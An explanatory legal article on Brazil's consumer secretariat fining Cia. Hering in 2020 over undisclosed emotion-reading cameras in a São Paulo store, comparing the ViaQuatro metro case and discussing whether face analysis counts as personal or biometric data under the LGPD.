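# Idec's complaint over facial recognition in a Hering clothing store

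## The store, the cameras and Idec's complaint

In February 2019 the Brazilian consumer association Idec challenged the clothing company Cia. Hering over cameras in one of its São Paulo stores. According to the trade press, the store used the cameras to read shoppers' facial expressions and find out whether they liked the clothes. Senacon, the consumer secretariat in Brazil's Ministry of Justice, opened a proceeding after Idec complained, and in August 2020 it fined the company R$58,767 for using the system without informing customers or obtaining their consent.

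Idec (Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor) describes itself as a non-profit association of consumers, founded in July 1987 and funded by its members. It can write to companies, complain to authorities and go to court, but it cannot punish companies or force them to answer its letters. Cia. Hering has its headquarters in Blumenau, in the southern state of Santa Catarina. Its *Report/19 Sustainability* (2020) marks the company's 140th anniversary.

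Senacon (Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor) can investigate and fine companies, which Idec cannot. Its Department of Consumer Protection and Defence, DPDC, ran the inquiry into Hering. The main law Senacon applies is the Consumer Protection Code, Law 8.078 of 1990 (the Consumer Code), which gives buyers basic rights such as clear information about what a supplier offers. A presidential decree, the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 2.181, de 20 de março de 1997* (1997), sets the general rules for penalties under the Code and organises the national system of consumer authorities that includes Senacon. The Code has no rule about facial recognition cameras, so a complaint about them had to rest on its general rights.

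Brazil had by then passed a law on personal data, but most of it did not yet apply. The general data protection law, or LGPD (Law 13.709), dates from August 2018. TozziniFreire's *SENACON julga abusivo uso de tecnologia para reconhecimento facial sem prévio consentimento*, part of a law firm's bulletin from September 2020, appeared alongside a timetable of the law's parts:

- The articles that created a national data protection authority, the ANPD, took effect on 28 December 2018.
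- The main rules, which cover the principles of data processing, the legal grounds for it and people's rights over their data, took effect in September 2020. Idec puts the delay down to the COVID-19 pandemic.
- The articles on fines and other sanctions were due to follow on 1 August 2021.

Idec's letter and Senacon's fine therefore both came before the main rules applied. Idec could not turn to the ANPD either. The law created the agency at the end of 2018, but the government had still not appointed its directors when TozziniFreire's lawyers wrote nearly two years later. In early 2019, anyone with a complaint about a shop's use of data had to take it to the consumer authorities or a judge.

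### The store in Morumbi Shopping

The store, in the Morumbi Shopping mall on Avenida Roque Petroni Júnior in São Paulo, was a concept store, where a retailer tries out new ways of selling. The public description of its cameras comes from a February 2019 article on the retail trade site Portal Novarejo, which Idec (2019) quoted in its letter to the company. According to the article, the cameras made it possible to "understand how consumers react" to the clothes on display, and the store could tell from customers' expressions whether they liked a particular product. The system could also build a profile of the store's visitors, which the article described as attractive "in times of hyperpersonalisation".

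The press also reported a second set of devices, sensors that registered "heat waves" according to shoppers' interest in the products around the store and produced a map of the areas that drew the most interest. It is unclear what "heat waves" means here. Retailers commonly use "heat map" for a floor plan coloured by how long people linger in each spot, and a device can make one by counting movement, without measuring body heat. Idec mentions the sensors once in its letter and asks nothing about them.

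Nearly everyone who has written about the case calls the camera system "facial recognition", which can mislead because in the narrow sense the term means face identification, or matching a face against stored faces to establish who someone is. Souza and Zanatta (2021), in *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil*, separate this from the analysis of expressions, in which a computer treats facial movements as signs of what a person thinks or feels. Michel Souza was a lawyer at Idec, so their article is close to an insider's account. The trade press described the analysis of expressions, or emotion inference, in the Hering store. The quoted passages do not show that the cameras could identify shoppers by name. They do not rule out that the cameras could recognise a returning shopper, and the remark about profiles and hyperpersonalisation hints that they might have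 been able to.

Hering said much less in public than the trade press did. Its corporate timeline (Cia. Hering, 2019) lists the launch of "Hering Experience", "an innovative store", as a step in its digital transformation. This is very probably the Morumbi store, though the entry gives no address and does not mention cameras.

Alves, Revoredo and Sales (2022), in *Direito à informação, proteção de dados do consumidor e utilização de reconhecimento*, rely on the Ministry of Justice's notice of the fine. They report that cameras throughout the store picked up customers' reactions to the garments and their preferences as they walked around, and that the company's stated purpose was to improve each customer's experience. A press report by Informe Manaus, *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*, described the purpose as marketing strategy. The two descriptions are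 compatible, since a store can use knowledge of customers' preferences for either purpose.

TozziniFreire adds that Hering stopped using the technology and that the records, allegedly kept only for a short time, were later deleted. The bulletin gives no source for the claim about how long the records were kept, but it almost certainly came from Hering. If so, the company conceded that the system had been running and had stored records, at least briefly.

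The accounts by Souza and Zanatta, by Alves and colleagues, and by TozziniFreire do not include the system's supplier, its accuracy, the number of people it recorded, or the dates when the cameras were turned on and off. Without an accuracy figure, it is unclear whether the system could distinguish a shopper who disliked a shirt from one who was tired or squinting at a price tag. All three accounts describe a case about a single store, so it is not a finding about Hering's shops in general.

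### What Idec wrote

Idec addressed its letter, dated 22 February, to Fabio Hering, the company's chief executive. Its central claim is that a company violates consumers' basic rights if it collects data through facial recognition without clearly informing them or obtaining their express consent. In the rest of the legal argument, Idec ties this claim to provisions already in force.

The first is article 5, item X, of the Brazilian Constitution, which protects intimacy, private life and a person's image. Idec also cited three of the basic rights in article 6 of the Consumer Code: safety, freedom of choice, and adequate and clear information. The right to information is the easiest to apply, because a shopper who does not know that a camera is reading her face has not been informed about it. She also lacks freedom of choice, because she cannot decide to avoid a store over cameras she does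 not know about. The right to safety is harder to apply, because the letter does not explain how the cameras endangered anyone. It makes sense here only if it extends to the safety of people's data.

Idec also invoked the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet use. Article 7, item VIII, gives people a right to clear and complete information on the collection, use, storage, processing and protection of their personal data. Of the provisions Idec cited, this was the closest fit in content because it was the only one that dealt expressly with personal data. But the Marco Civil sets out the rights of internet users, and a shopper in a clothing store is not obviously using the internet. Idec did not address this problem in its letter.

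For the harms, Idec borrowed. It had already sued ViaQuatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, over cameras that read passengers' reactions to advertisements (a suit in which, as Idec (2023) later reported, an appeal court raised the penalty to R$500,000). The letter quotes at length from the public prosecutors' opinion on which the judge in that suit had relied in granting an injunction. The prosecutors saw several risks when a company collects people's data, processes it and sells it on:

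- The company can sort consumers into profiles and favour one group over another, which opens the way to discrimination by sex or race.
- If its security fails, criminals can use the data for fraud.
- People's images can become public against their will.
- Marketers can aim techniques at people who never asked for them.

These concerns are reasonable, but the prosecutors wrote about a metro operator, and Idec had no evidence that any of these things had happened at Hering. The prosecutors treated selling data to others as part of the practice, but it does not appear in the press passages that Idec quoted about the store. In its letter, Idec described what could go wrong and asked questions to find out whether any of it had.

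Idec then turned to the LGPD. It conceded that the law was not yet in force, but said it gave "indications" of what proper handling of personal data requires. Idec pointed to two of the law's foundations, informational self-determination (a person's control over information about herself) and consumer protection. It cited article 7, which requires every use of personal data to fit one of a closed list of legal grounds, and singled out consent. It also quoted the law's definition of processing, a long list of operations that includes collection, classification, storage and extraction.

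This part of the letter has two weaknesses. Consent is only one of the grounds in article 7, and Alves and colleagues name another, legitimate interest, on which a company might try to rely. The definition of processing covers operations on personal data, and Idec assumed that reading an unnamed shopper's face produces personal data, which turned out to be one of the main points of dispute in cases of this kind. Still, the LGPD was useful in a letter meant to get answers, because it showed Hering the standard by which people would judge its cameras once the law applied.

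### The seven questions

The letter ended with seven questions and a request for answers within ten days of receipt. Most of the questions match a point in the legal argument.

1. Is the facial recognition in operation? Idec had only press reports to go on. A concept store is partly a showcase, and a "no" would have left little to complain about.
2. How does the company obtain consumers' consent? The wording takes for granted that it had to. Whatever Hering answered (a sign at the door, a tick-box in an app, nothing at all), Idec would have had something definite to hold up against the law.
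3. Does the system record the "emotions" of children and adolescents? The quotation marks are Idec's. Families shop for clothes together, and a camera pointed at a rack takes in whoever stands there. The LGPD asks for a parent's specific consent before a company processes a child's data on the basis of consent, which a store could hardly obtain from passers-by.
4. What information does the company store, and how? A system can read an expression, add one to a tally and discard the image, or it can keep the image. In the second case there is something to leak, and something that staff could later put to another use.
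5. Does it share the data with third parties, and with which ones? Idec had put "data sharing" in the letter's subject line. Even without any sale, a retailer that buys in a camera system may leave images in the hands of the supplier.
6. What security does the company use, and does it anonymise the information? Security bears on the risk of fraud. Anonymisation, the removal of whatever links data to a person, matters more for the law, because the LGPD does not in general treat properly anonymised data as personal data. A company that could show it anonymised everything at once would have had its best defence here.
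7. How does the system draw up the profile of visitors that the press had reported, and from what information? A profile might be a statistic about the crowd, for instance that most visitors on a Saturday are women under forty. It might also be a file on one person that grows with each visit, and for that the cameras would have to know her again when she returned.

The seventh question was probably the most important for working out what kind of system this was. Unfortunately, it came last, even though the answer would have shown how much the other six mattered.

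### From the letter to the inquiry

Souza and Zanatta mention no reply from Hering between Idec's letter and the Secretariat's proceeding. The company's position is on record only through later reports of the case, which give no answer from Hering to several of the seven questions, including whether the system recorded children, whether anyone outside the company received data and how the profiles were built.

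According to TozziniFreire, Senacon acted on a complaint from Idec. The department DPDC began with a preliminary inquiry, in which an authority gathers information before deciding whether to bring a case. The law firm Azevedo Sette summarised the suspicion that Hering had used face recognition to capture customers' reactions to the clothes on its racks, in order to profile them and tailor what the store offered. The inquiry seems to have begun in 2019, the year in the file number 08012.001387/2019-11, which Matos (2021) gives in *Reconhecimento facial para fins publicitários e a proteção do consumidor*, a law thesis on the case.

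The inquiry clearly drew on Idec's letter. Azevedo Sette's summary lists the concerns as a lack of security, freedom of choice and the right to clear information, the same three rights that Idec had picked out of article 6 of the Consumer Code, in the same order. The summary also mentions the sharing of data with third parties. Idec had raised this as a question in its letter, backed by a quotation from the metro case, and a government department had now set out to examine it.

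The preliminary inquiry led to a sanctioning proceeding, in which Hering could be fined. According to Souza and Zanatta, Idec took part as an interested third party and submitted statements and opinions to help Senacon decide the case.

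## Senacon's ruling and the size of the fine

Senacon decided the case in August 2020, about eighteen months after Idec wrote to Hering. That was quick for Senacon, whose staff took until 2019 to recommend a fine against the clothing chain Marisa for selling a boys' T-shirt with an offensive slogan in 2013. The technical note on that case (Senacon, 2019) illustrates how these proceedings usually run. DPDC first writes to the company with questions. If it then finds signs of a breach, it opens a formal proceeding and names the articles it thinks the company has broken. The company files a defence and later its closing arguments, and the staff write up the facts, the law and a proposed penalty.

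The Hering case followed this course at least in outline, from preliminary inquiry to sanctioning proceeding to fine. Neither TozziniFreire, which discussed the decision about a month later, nor Alves and colleagues give the day it was issued.

The case was a slightly odd one for a federal department to handle. In the Marisa note, Senacon explained that DPDC deals with matters of general interest and national scope, and pointed out that Marisa had sold the shirt all over Brazil. Hering's cameras were in one shop, in a state with its own consumer agency, Procon-SP. The department probably took the case because a chain can extend a trial in one store to all the others. The accounts of the case do not mention any objection from Hering on this ground.

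### From the cameras to an abusive practice

TozziniFreire gives the fullest account of Senacon's reasoning. Laid out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. The store captured customers' reactions to the clothes.
2. It did not tell them beforehand, and they did not consent.
3. By doing this, the company breached its duty to inform and violated its customers' personality rights, which in Brazilian civil law are a person's rights over her own image, privacy, name and honour.
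4. The company therefore committed an abusive practice, the Consumer Code's term for conduct that takes unfair advantage of consumers.

Hering does not deny the first two steps, which are factual, in any of its reported defences. The remaining steps are legal, so it matters which articles Senacon had in mind.

The duty to inform most obviously comes from article 6, item III, of the Consumer Code, the right to adequate and clear information, which Idec had cited in its letter. Alves and colleagues add article 43, which requires a supplier to notify consumers in writing when it opens a file of their personal and consumption data, unless they requested the file. This is the closest the Code comes to a rule on collecting data, but the article also bars negative information more than five years old, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of credit records. It would fit the Hering case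 well only if the cameras built up a file on each returning customer, rather than only counting smiles. Article 43 is part of Alves and colleagues' own analysis and isn't among the legal grounds that the lawyers Michel Souza and Rafael Zanatta later briefly listed for the ruling.

That list comes from lecture slides for the São Paulo public defender's office. *Reconhecimento facial* (Souza and Zanatta, 2023) gives the legal basis as "Código de Defesa do Consumidor, art. 20, Código Civil e Constituição Federal". Article 20 here is almost certainly that of the Civil Code, though the punctuation would also allow the Consumer Code. Article 20 of the Civil Code lets a person stop the unauthorised use of her image if the use harms her honour or serves a commercial purpose. Article 20 of the Consumer Code covers defective services and lets a customer demand a repeat of the work, a refund or a lower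 price. The slides also say that Senacon found a violation of the consumer's personality rights, and elsewhere they place those rights in the Civil Code.

The part of the ruling about consent seems to come from the Civil Code. The Consumer Code requires a shop to inform its customers but does not say that it needs their permission to observe them, and the LGPD, which does deal with consent, had not taken effect. Article 20 of the Civil Code requires a person's authorisation for commercial use of their image. It does not fit the case perfectly, because it provides for a ban on publishing, displaying or using an image at the request of the person shown, and Senacon was acting for shoppers who mostly did not know that a camera had analysed their faces.

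The finding of an abusive practice most likely rests on article 39 of the Consumer Code, which gives an open-ended list of such practices. Alves and colleagues instead point to article 37, on abusive advertising, which is less convincing because a camera that watches a shopper is not an advertisement. Senacon faced the same problem in the Marisa case, which DPDC opened under both articles. CONAR, the advertising industry's self-regulator, replied that the slogan was a feature of the shirt and not an advertisement. In its final note, Senacon relied on article 39, specifically the item that forbids a supplier to exploit a consumer's weakness or ignorance to push its goods. The same item could cover shoppers who did not know about the cameras, though the published summaries of the Hering ruling do not mention it.

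Senacon seems to have dropped two of the original suspicions that Azevedo Sette listed, poor security and data sharing, since neither appears in TozziniFreire's summary of the ruling. Perhaps Senacon could not prove them, but it did not need to, because the lack of notice was enough for the ruling.

### Hering's defence

Hering said that it wanted to improve the customer's shopping experience. Alves and colleagues think this made no difference to the breach, and they are right. A good purpose might justify using data without consent under a law that weighs the company's interests against the customer's. But the right to information involves no such weighing, since a shop with a good reason for reading faces can still put up a sign. Senacon had also held Marisa liable regardless of motive, over a shirt with the slogan "Great Rapers Tonight". Marisa said that someone had left out a "p", and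 Senacon accepted that the mistake was unintentional, but the Consumer Code allows suppliers to be held liable without fault. Senacon's staff considered good faith only when calculating the fine.

The other two defences were that the store had kept the records only briefly and had since deleted them. According to TozziniFreire, Senacon still upheld the finding against the company because the store had not told customers about the processing in advance.

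If a camera reads a shopper's face on Tuesday and the store deletes the record on Friday, the deletion protects her from later leaks and new uses of the data. But she needed the information on Tuesday, when she could still have decided to shop somewhere else, and deleting the record can't restore that choice. Marisa had similarly argued that it took the shirt off sale within 48 hours and offered refunds. Senacon treated this as a reason to lower the fine, but not to drop the case.

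Hering's defence about deletion would have been a good answer to a charge of poor security, but the company was accused of telling customers nothing. By raising deletion, it conceded that there had been something to tell them.

### How Senacon arrived at R$58,767

Article 57 of the Consumer Code allows fines of between 200 and three million times the UFIR, a tax unit that the government abolished in 2000. At the unit's last value, the limits were R$213 and R$3.2 million, and authorities now adjust them for inflation. A 1997 presidential decree on penalties requires authorities to consider how serious the breach was, how much harm it did, what the company gained and how rich the company is. The fine is lower for a first offence or prompt steps to limit the damage, and higher for repeat offences, intent or harm to children.

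Senacon turns these factors into a number with a formula from an ordinance of 2016. The Marisa note is valuable because Senacon showed its working. The staff gave the breach a factor of 2 for seriousness, 5 for the extent of the harm and 100 for the size of the company. They multiplied these by 0.004% of Marisa's monthly gross revenue of R$81.2 million, or about R$3,246:

2 × 5 × 100 × R$3,246 ≈ R$3.25 million

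They then halved the fine because it was a first offence and Marisa had acted quickly to withdraw the shirt. That left R$1.62 million, which they thought far too much for a company that had sold 251 shirts for a total of R$6,523. They cut the fine again, to R$200,000, because the decree requires the authority to consider what the company gained, and an ordinance cannot override a decree.

TozziniFreire reports two mitigating factors for Hering: it was a first offence, and the company had stopped using the technology. Nearly the same two factors halved Marisa's fine. If Senacon also halved Hering's fine, it started from R$117,534. With the multipliers from the Marisa case, that amount would imply annual revenue of about R$35 million, but Hering's sales were roughly R$1 billion a year.

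The fine was therefore much smaller than the calculation in the Marisa case would suggest. Senacon may have used lower multipliers, or cut the total at the end as it did for Marisa. It may also have counted only the revenue of the Morumbi store, which would suit a ruling about a single shop. This is a guess, but the last explanation seems the most plausible, partly because R$58,767 looks like the output of a formula rather than a number somebody plainly chose, like R$200,000.

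### Was it enough?

The fine was tiny relative to Hering's sales, equal to about half an hour of revenue, averaged over day and night. Marisa, a company of similar size based on the revenue in the technical note, faced a fine more than three times as large for a misprint on 251 shirts. One difference is that Marisa's product was for children, whom Senacon regards as especially vulnerable consumers. Hering did not answer Idec's question about whether the cameras recorded children. If it had said yes, its fine might well have been higher.

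The gap with Facebook's fine is far larger. Senacon fined the company R$6.6 million on 23 August 2022, a date given by Digital Policy Alert, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. IAPP (2022), the international association of privacy professionals, reported that 443,000 Brazilians were affected. The fine was therefore about 112 times Hering's, but only R$15 per person affected. At that rate, Hering's fine would correspond to about 3,900 shoppers, and a store in a large mall could have that many within weeks. Nobody has published the number of people Hering's cameras recorded, so the two fines cannot be compared per person.

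According to IAPP, Senacon had overturned its case about Facebook's failure to inform users in July, but went ahead with the fine after Facebook did not acknowledge any wrongdoing. Hering, by contrast, had already turned its system off.

A fine of R$58,767 seems unlikely to deter a large retailer. If the data have any value for marketing, the fine is a modest cost of trying out a camera system. The discounts weaken the deterrent further, because a company can switch the system off when somebody complains and have its fine reduced both for stopping and for having a clean record.

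The case for the ruling has to rest on its usefulness to other companies rather than on the fine. The law firm TozziniFreire called it an important warning to the technology sector, since Senacon was punishing misuse of data before the LGPD applied. The firm advises companies on data protection, so it has an interest in making such rulings sound alarming, but its bulletin had some evidence. Juliana Domingues, the head of Senacon, had told the newspaper Valor Econômico that more than 30 investigations into consumer data were under way. Companies that might be next could learn from the ruling that Senacon regarded secret face reading as an abusive practice under a law from 1990.

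Hering's conduct also suggests that publicity mattered more than the fine. It stopped using the cameras before Senacon set the penalty, so the size of the penalty cannot have been the reason. It may have stopped because of the press coverage, Idec's letter or the inquiry, or because the trial had ended. On balance, the fine was too small to deter anyone by itself, and the precedent matters only if companies expect the next fine to be bigger. A company that offended again would at least lose the discount for a clean record.

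Fines of this kind go to the Diffuse Rights Defence Fund, a public fund for collective interests, so none of the money was for the shoppers. A customer who wanted compensation would have had to sue. It is unclear whether Hering paid the fine. Alves and colleagues write that the company "had to pay" it, but this does not show that it did. They do not mention an appeal, and neither do TozziniFreire or the 2023 lecture slides.

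### What commentators made of it

Academic writers have mostly approved of the ruling and called for further action. Matos argues that the cameras harmed consumers and citizens in general, and that this harm shows an urgent need for regulation, with public and private bodies constantly auditing the technology. In their lecture, Souza and Zanatta present Hering as one of four model cases, alongside two about São Paulo's metro lines and one about a health insurer that required face scans from patients. They see a trend towards remedies that end an unlawful practice without necessarily including compensation. The Hering case fits this trend only in part, because the practice had already ended when Senacon ruled.

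Alves and colleagues treat the case as an example of behavioural advertising, in which a company targets advertisements at people based on what it knows about their behaviour. In their conclusion, they say that Hering used the cameras for targeted campaigns. The evidence does not support this, since neither their own description of the case nor TozziniFreire's mentions any campaign.

Alves and colleagues argue more convincingly that a clear sign would not have solved Hering's problem. A shopper who did not want her data in the company's database would have had to stay outside, and they think forcing this choice on her is itself abusive.

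Souza and Zanatta nevertheless support Bill 2537 of 2019, which would require such signs, and believe that Hering would have broken it too. That is doubtful, because the text they quote applies to shops that use facial recognition "with the aim of identifying consumers". A store that read customers' expressions without trying to identify them could argue that the bill did not apply to it.

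## Whether reading an unnamed face uses personal data

A shop that reads faces without trying to identify anyone can argue that it handles no personal data and that the LGPD therefore does not apply to it. This argument did not decide Hering's case, because Senacon relied on older laws, but a shop that installed the same cameras today would very probably make it first.

### What a camera does with a face

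The term "facial recognition" covers several operations. InternetLab (2020), in a guide written with Idec, uses it even for systems that infer personal characteristics from a face. It is easier to see what is in dispute by following the steps a system takes:

1. It finds the face. Software searches each video frame for a face and marks its position. A system that stops here performs only face detection.
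2. It measures the face. Software turns features such as the position of the mouth and eyebrows into numbers. One supplier described a product that locates about 80 points on each face.
3. It classifies or compares the numbers. In face categorisation, it assigns the face to a class, such as "woman" or "smiling". In face identification, it looks for a match among stored faces.
4. It keeps or discards the result. The system can keep the image, the numbers (called a template), only the conclusion, or nothing.

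Four cameras that a shop might install show how much the later steps matter.

| Camera | What it does after finding a face | What it keeps | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor counter | Adds one to a total | The total | Detection |
| Smile logger | Estimates age group and expression, then discards the image | A row such as "25–34, smiling, 15:42" | Categorisation |
| Returning-customer camera | Compares the face with those of earlier visitors | A template and a history of visits for each person | Identification |
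| Suspect camera | Compares the face with a list of suspects | The list and any matches | Identification |

A camera used to recognize returning customers may identify a shopper only as visitor 4,172, but the system can still hold a record of everything she has looked at since March. A camera used to spot suspects has to measure every face that comes through the door, because each face must be compared with the list to establish whether it is there. Counting visitors is the easiest use to defend, and a beam of light across the entrance could count them about as well.

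The Hering system, as the trade press described it, was closest to the smile logger, though the reported visitor profiles would fit the returning-customer camera better. Hering's defence that it had deleted its records makes the system harder to classify, because a smile logger that discards images at once has none left to delete. The records may have been only rows of ages and smiles, though a company would have little reason to delete those. No published account of the case mentions a technical inspection, so it is unclear whether the store kept images or templates.

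An inspection would have been useful because cameras used to analyse faces look the same from outside as cameras used to recognise them. In *Análise facial e proteção de dados pessoais*, a 2025 article in a São Paulo law journal, Arakaki points out that the two kinds of system differ more in purpose and result than in technique.

### The advertising screens on Line 4

ViaQuatro, the metro operator that Idec was already suing when it wrote to Hering, has made the industry's argument most fully. In 2018 the company installed "interactive digital doors", advertising panels with cameras, in seven stations on Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. About 350,000 people passed through, according to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*. Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court* reported that the software came from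 AdMobilize, an American company.

In an expert opinion addressed to the judge, the international digital rights organisation Access Now explained that AdMobilize counted a "view" when a face was turned to within five degrees of the sensor for more than half a second. From each view, the software estimated the person's gender, one of four age groups and one of seven "emotions": angry, happy, calm, sad, neutral, surprised or disgusted. The children's rights group Instituto Alana (2019) noted that ViaQuatro had advertised in its own press releases that the system could distinguish the reactions of adults, young people and children.

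Idec asked the court to stop the collection and order at least R$100 million in collective damages. The public prosecutors supported an injunction, and the judge gave ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of delay. She later had the company cover the lenses with stickers. ViaQuatro eventually turned the screens back on with the cameras covered, which suggests it could show advertisements without watching anyone's face. The judge confirmed that the injunction had never prohibited using the screens this way.

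The judgment of 7 May 2021 carries the letterhead of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), although it is the work of a trial judge, Patrícia Martins Conceição. It records ViaQuatro's defence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The cameras detect faces and expressions, but do not recognise anyone.
2. The system stores no images.
3. It produces only statistics, which nobody can trace to a particular passenger.
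4. Therefore it processes no personal data.

"Detection" is too loose a word in the first step of the argument. ViaQuatro itself told the court that the system recorded gender, age group and emotions, which makes it a categorisation system. Access Now made this one of its main points, and it is right. But this correction does not defeat the argument, because a company can categorise people without knowing who they are.

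The other steps depended on how the equipment worked, and the two sides' experts disagreed about that. ViaQuatro filed an opinion in which the Instituto Brasileiro de Peritos said the system's statistics were anonymous from the start. Idec replied with an opinion by Teofilo, Kurtz and colleagues at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society, who argued that ViaQuatro had not shown that it anonymised the data properly. ViaQuatro also wanted to use a report by the expert Raul Spiguel from a separate suit, which three individuals had brought against the company and lost.

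The judge refused to admit Spiguel's report because Idec and the other parties had taken no part in that suit and had no chance to question the expert. She added that the expert had tested identical equipment instead of the units in the stations. ViaQuatro could have asked for a new examination but did not, even though its whole defence was about what its equipment did.

As a result, ViaQuatro lost largely on the burden of proof. The judge held that the company had to show that it neither stored passengers' data nor recognised their faces, and that it had failed to do so. She did not go as far as finding that the cameras identified people. She also gave a reason that did not depend on the missing evidence, writing that even without any recognition, the company had collected passengers' images for commercial purposes without their knowledge or consent.

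She found that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' right to their image, their basic rights as consumers (notably the right to information), and the LGPD's special protection for sensitive personal data. The cameras were older than the LGPD, but she applied it because her orders concerned future conduct. She ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting images and other personal data through the equipment without passengers' prior consent.

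The judge awarded R$100,000 of the R$100 million Idec had requested, partly because there was no proof that ViaQuatro had shared the images or stored them permanently. She also worried that the full amount might harm the metro service or push up fares. Both sides appealed, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro*. On 10 May 2023 the appeal court raised the award to R$500,000, or about R$1.43 for each of the 350,000 people. Idec noted at the time that ViaQuatro could appeal again, and it is unclear whether the company did.

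Idec's announcement called this sum a "fine", which makes the comparison with Hering misleading. A court awarded the R$500,000 against ViaQuatro in a civil suit, as compensation for collective moral damage. Senacon imposed Hering's R$58,767 as an administrative fine after its own proceeding. Both sums were meant for the same public fund, but the award being eight and a half times larger does not show how much worse anyone judged ViaQuatro's conduct to be.

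### A face comes before a statistic

The best reply to the anonymity argument is that a system must capture a face before it can turn it into a statistic. Teofilo and colleagues divide the process into three phases: the camera captures the face, the software builds a mathematical model of it and draws inferences, and the results go into a database, which is the only part that could be anonymous. They add that data protection laws set no minimum duration for processing, so a company that holds facial data for a few milliseconds has still processed it.

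ViaQuatro's own evidence supports this. Spiguel wrote that the program discarded the image and the captured points after finishing its calculations. As Access Now observed, the program must therefore have held them until then.

The LGPD's definitions also favour this reply. The official text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018), defines personal data as information related to an "identified or identifiable" natural person. The data doesn't need to include a name if someone could work out who the person is, and a clear picture of a face is one of the most common ways to do that. Passports carry photographs for this reason. The law also lists elimination as a processing operation, so deleting a record of a face counts as processing it.

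The definition of anonymisation supports the same conclusion. Anonymisation is the use of reasonable technical means through which data "loses" the possibility of association with an individual. Data must have had that possibility to lose it, so a shop that says it immediately anonymises faces concedes that it starts with personal data.

A company's strongest version of the defence is that nobody can identify a person from an image that exists for a tenth of a second inside a sealed device. The legal test is whether identification is possible by reasonable means available at the time. But the company chose the device and its settings, and could usually change those settings to save the images. Confirming that a device is sealed also takes careful inspection, which ViaQuatro never requested.

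Under article 12 of the LGPD, anonymised data that the system keeps afterwards is not personal data unless someone can reverse the process with reasonable effort or has done so using only their own means. A monthly total of smiles is clearly anonymised under this test, but a row recording "25–34, smiling, 15:42" may not be if the shop can compare it with a loyalty card used at the till three minutes later. Teofilo and colleagues raised a similar concern about the metro, where the operator, ViaQuatro, might combine the time of an image with the database of São Paulo's travel card. They showed that this was a risk, but not that ViaQuatro had done it.

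### Singled out without a name

Another reply is that a company can affect a person without learning who she is. Access Now quotes a European advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, which gave the example of a display that shows different advertisements according to the viewer's age or gender. The display can put her in a group and select an advertisement without her name.

This reply works well against a camera that recognises returning customers. If a shop can pick the same visitor out of a crowd each time she walks in, she is identifiable in the ordinary sense, and it would be strange if the shop could escape the law by never asking her name. The LGPD could be clearer on this point. Article 12 says that data used to build the behavioural profile of a particular person may also count as personal data "if identified", and a company would certainly stress those last two words. But Article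 12 extends the basic definition of personal data rather than replacing it, and that definition still covers people who are merely identifiable.

The reply is weaker when applied to a system that records smiles only for a monthly report. Once the shopper leaves, nothing in the report distinguishes her from anyone else, and nobody treats her differently because of it. If the same system changes the screen in front of her, she is treated differently, but that alone does not make the stored result personal data. The argument about capture fits a system like the one reported at Hering better.

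Arakaki, who works for São Paulo's transport regulator, is more sympathetic to the companies. He argues that face-analysis systems do not aim to identify people and that the features they collect are generally insufficient to do so. This is a good reason to doubt Teofilo and colleagues' suggestion that every set of facial measurements works like a fingerprint. Measurements that are good for telling smiles from frowns might be poor for telling one woman from another. But Arakaki's argument doesn't answer the point about capture, because the system takes those measurements from a picture of the shopper's face.

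### Whether the data are also biometric

If capturing a face is enough, even the visitor counter briefly processes personal data. The consequences are modest. The shop must be open about what it is doing and have a legal ground, which for ordinary personal data does not have to be consent.

Whether the data are biometric matters much more, because the LGPD classes biometric data linked to a natural person as sensitive. The grounds for processing sensitive data are narrower and do not include a company's legitimate interests. The law does not define biometric data.

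The judge in the ViaQuatro case used a definition from a 2019 decree, which covers measurable features, including the shape of the face, that might be collected for automated recognition. She concluded that even face detection alone "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". Her wording is cautious, but the conclusion is probably too broad, because it would place a camera that counts people under the same strict rules as one that checks their faces against a list of suspects.

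Industry groups want a much narrower definition of biometric data. Zetta's *Dados Biométricos no Setor Financeiro e de Pagamentos* (2025), a paper from the financial sector, treats photos and videos as biometric only when a company processes them to identify someone uniquely. Brasscom (2025), which represents technology companies, adds that tools that only detect attributes should not count as biometric unless a company links them to personal identification. On this view, the smile logger would not process sensitive data.

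Both groups say European regulators take a similar view. Access Now relies on a 2012 European opinion that counted categorisation among the uses of biometric systems. That opinion shows that the smile logger uses biometric technology, but it does not settle whether Brazilian law should treat the data as sensitive.

The narrow definition seems more faithful to the reason for protecting biometrics, which is that people cannot change their faces if someone misuses a template. But data that are not biometric can still be personal, and therefore covered by the LGPD. Industry's argument about the definition of biometrics is sometimes easy to mistake for an argument that no law applies.

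The ANPD could settle the question. According to its *Nota Técnica nº 23/2025*, it asked for comments between 2 June and 1 August 2025 on 18 questions, which covered topics including definitions and facial recognition. A 2026 response to an information request, published on gov.br, still listed biometric data as a priority on the ANPD's 2025–2026 regulatory agenda.

### Do expressions show what shoppers feel?

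The argument so far assumes that the cameras do what their sellers promise. The reported purpose of Hering's system was to learn from customers' faces whether they liked the clothes. This requires inferring a feeling from a facial movement, and then an opinion about a shirt from that feeling.

The main scientific review casts serious doubt on the inference from movement to feeling. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers examined more than 1,000 studies for a 68-page article in 2019, on which Access Now relied in the ViaQuatro case. They found three problems:

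- People do not express the same emotion reliably through the same movements.
- No movement belongs to only one emotion. People smile out of politeness or embarrassment as well as happiness.
- Researchers have not sufficiently studied how culture and context change the way people express emotions.

Barrett has estimated that angry people scowl roughly 30% of the time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 shoppers dislike a shirt and that dislike produces a scowl as often as anger does, which is a generous assumption. The camera records 30 of them scowling and misses the other 70. If just 5% of the remaining 900 shoppers scowl for an unrelated reason, such as bad lighting or a sore foot, that adds 45 scowls. The camera then counts 75 unhappy customers and is wrong about 45 of them. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that when most shoppers are content, unrelated scowls can outnumber those caused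 by dislike even if they are rare.

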